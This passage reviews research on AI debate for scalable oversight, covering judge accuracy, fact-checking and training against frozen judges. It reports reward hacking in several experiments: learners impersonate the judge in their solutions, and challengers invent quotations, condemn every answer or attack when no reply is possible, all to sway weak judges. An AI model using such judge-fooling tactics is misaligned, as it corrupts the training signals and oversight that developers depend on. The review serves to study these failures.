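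The first objection matters more for training. A challenger rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to argue against true answers deliberately, while a sincere critic does so only by mistake. A judge that follows the challenger whether it is right or wrong would then reject many true answers.

### A few facts can mislead a judge

One possible remedy is to give the judge its own source of facts. In a small test in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters had descriptions of the continents. The judge did not, but could ask another model whether a statement from the debate matched those descriptions.

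| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row covers only 39 debates, while each of the others covers 318. If twenty checks were no better than five, a set of 39 debates would still have no dishonest wins about 12% of the time.

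The larger judge went wrong mostly when the fact-checker called a true statement false. For example, the text said a penalty had been paid but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no" when asked if it had been paid without dispute. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant remark by the dishonest side, and then trusted that side about everything else. An anchor therefore has to be both correct and relevant to the disputed point. A designer who allows the judge only a few checks should probably let the honest side help choose them.

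### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

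| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People who heard from a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group improved more, but it started about ten points lower and so had more room to rise. It finished about nine points higher than the consultant group. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

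A judge who is right 57.6% of the time also enforces little. If errors are equally common in both directions, f × v − e is about 0.15, so the penalty has to be at least 6.6 times the gain from lying. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after the debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. On the same assumption, the required penalty falls to about 3.3 times the gain.

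Pooling copies of one AI model did not help. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so a lone judge was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. With three judges, however, the difference between the two kinds of group was not significant. Groups of seven were no more accurate than groups of three.

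The comparison does not show that people are better judges than models. Most of the models probably knew the facts from their training data, so debate could add little, and the models usually ended up more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The model that produced all the debates had not been trained against these judges.

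### Training against a frozen judge

Even a fairly accurate judge can become unreliable when a learner is trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards. The learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The math problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The learner started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

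Each training step worked as follows:

1. The learner reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The challenger, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the learner, the learner earns 0.75 and the challenger 0.25.
4. Training updates the shared model in both roles.

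Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the true answers. Except in that last case, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

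Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Its advantage at the peak is only two points, which matters less than the later decline without a challenger. The learner's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. The learner had begun to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

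With a challenger, the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer, and the learner's accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training then. The changing share of true answers explains little of the difference. At the error rates in the first example, raising that share from 65% to 75% lowers the correlation by only about 0.02.

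These results warrant some caution. The figures pool four debate runs and three runs without a challenger, but only one run used true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the learner to solve problems. Slower training may explain some of the delay in the judge's decline.

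Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the learner exploited it faster than before. When the learner had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

### The word limit

The result depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any that ran over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the challenger won on almost every problem. The learner's accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

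Limiting critiques to 150 words lowers e by making it harder to talk the judge out of a true answer, but it can also lower f × v, because some errors take longer to explain. The challenger could still search for a flaw at length, because its private reasoning had no such limit.

Even with the limit, the challenger did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing the challenger to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They keep only the learner's first answer once the system is in use. On this view, a dishonest critique does harm only if it changes which answers training favours.

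Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. The judge then deteriorated fastest with no challenger, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the learner could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the weakened judge trained the learner to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. The learner's reply made no difference with the normal judge. The challenger also behaved worse with the weakened judge, inventing quotations from the learner's solution and writing its accusations in capital letters.

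In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the learner and trained only the challenger, this time with the true answers. The challenger became reasonably good at saying whether a solution was right when that was its task, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. In the terms of the condition, f can be high while v stays low, so much of the remaining gap seems to be a judgement gap, which a better search for errors wouldn't close.

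### When challengers mislead the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with open models in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, with less reassuring results. The learner's accuracy rose in every run. As they had expected, debate with a weak judge did better than consultancy and worse than training on the true answers. But in the longer version of their debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps.

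The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling it incomplete as a proof. In the longer debates it also learned to agree at first and then attack in its final turn, when the learner could no longer answer. The weak judge usually sided with the challenger. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, got worse in the same way but more slowly.

A learner's accuracy can rise while its judge gets worse, because the judge may still accept true answers more often than false ones. Suppose the judge at first rejects 10% of true answers and 60% of false ones, and later rejects 80% and 95%. If 90% of the learner's answers are true, the judge's accuracy drops from 87% to under 28%, but it still accepts 20% of true answers and only 5% of false ones. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same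 problem, so a low average did no harm, and that 15-point gap would still push the learner towards true answers.

However, the margin f × v − e falls from 0.5 to 0.15 in this example, so the penalty needed to outweigh a given gain from lying is more than three times as large. A small margin was enough in the mathematics experiments because nothing rewarded false answers for any other reason, so the gain from lying, g, was close to zero. A small margin might not be enough where people or other graders prefer a false answer.

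The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the learner's own model |
| Problems | hard enough to leave room for improvement | harder part of the MATH dataset, which the learner had nearly mastered |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (several hundred words) |
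| Last word | challenger, or learner if it may reply | challenger |
| Runs | four with debate | one random seed |

Wells and colleagues blame two rules of their game for the failure. The challenger gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the challenger when the learner can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues had both rules, and its judge remained reliable for much longer. So the rules don't produce the failure by themselves.

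The word limit is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw challengers dominate when they left it out. The results don't match fully, though, since accuracy collapsed in those runs but rose in the runs by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also point to the easier problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict the learner's reasoning. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

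It's also unclear whether the challenger needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and keeping those the judge scored best. On programming problems, choosing the solutions with the best scores lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented the drop, and choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed challenger was no better than none.

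The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only pick from what a model already produces, so it would miss tricks that the model discovers only after many rounds of reward, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed challenger might handle selected solutions but fail against a learner that has had time to adapt. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions.

Prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger states probabilities, has had less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on it with rewards designed to follow the theory, but still report misaligned incentives.

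### Questions without an answer key

All the training results above concern tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers most want debate for tasks that no program can check, such as judging a research plan. Arcadia Alignment argues that a method that fails on checkable tasks will almost certainly fail on tasks that can't be checked this way. This is a good reason to start with mathematics, and it makes failures there more informative than successes.

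One reason is that a judge of mathematics doesn't depend entirely on the debate. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could solve two-thirds of the problems alone and compare its result with the learner's. A judge deciding whether an experiment rests on a doubtful assumption has no equivalent shortcut. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such questions. Their weakened judge is the closest test so far because it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Debate slowed its decline but didn't prevent it.

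Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could be especially useful on open-ended work, where a hidden assumption is hard to notice but easier to recognise once pointed out. They haven't tested this. The debates about little-known science are closer to open-ended work than mathematics is, and in those debates the gains for people were modest and the results for models were mixed.

Ways of fooling the judge may also generalise better than skill at the task. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, a learner rewarded for true answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller for a learner rewarded by the judge. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge on one question tends to work on others, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a small share of questions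 that the judge can't assess could teach a learner to mislead it on the rest as well.

For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This gives a useful estimate of how often the weak judge accepts false answers, but the estimate will be too low if both judges accept some of the same ones. Suppose the weak judge accepts 40 of 100 false answers, and the stronger judge accepts 20 of those 40 but rejects the other 80. The developer will then count 80 false answers, of which the weak judge accepted 20, and report a false acceptance rate of 25% instead of 40%. Using a stronger judge from a different family of models should reduce the overlap. A developer can also include forecasts that can be checked later and documents with errors planted by experts, since their answers don't depend on any judge.
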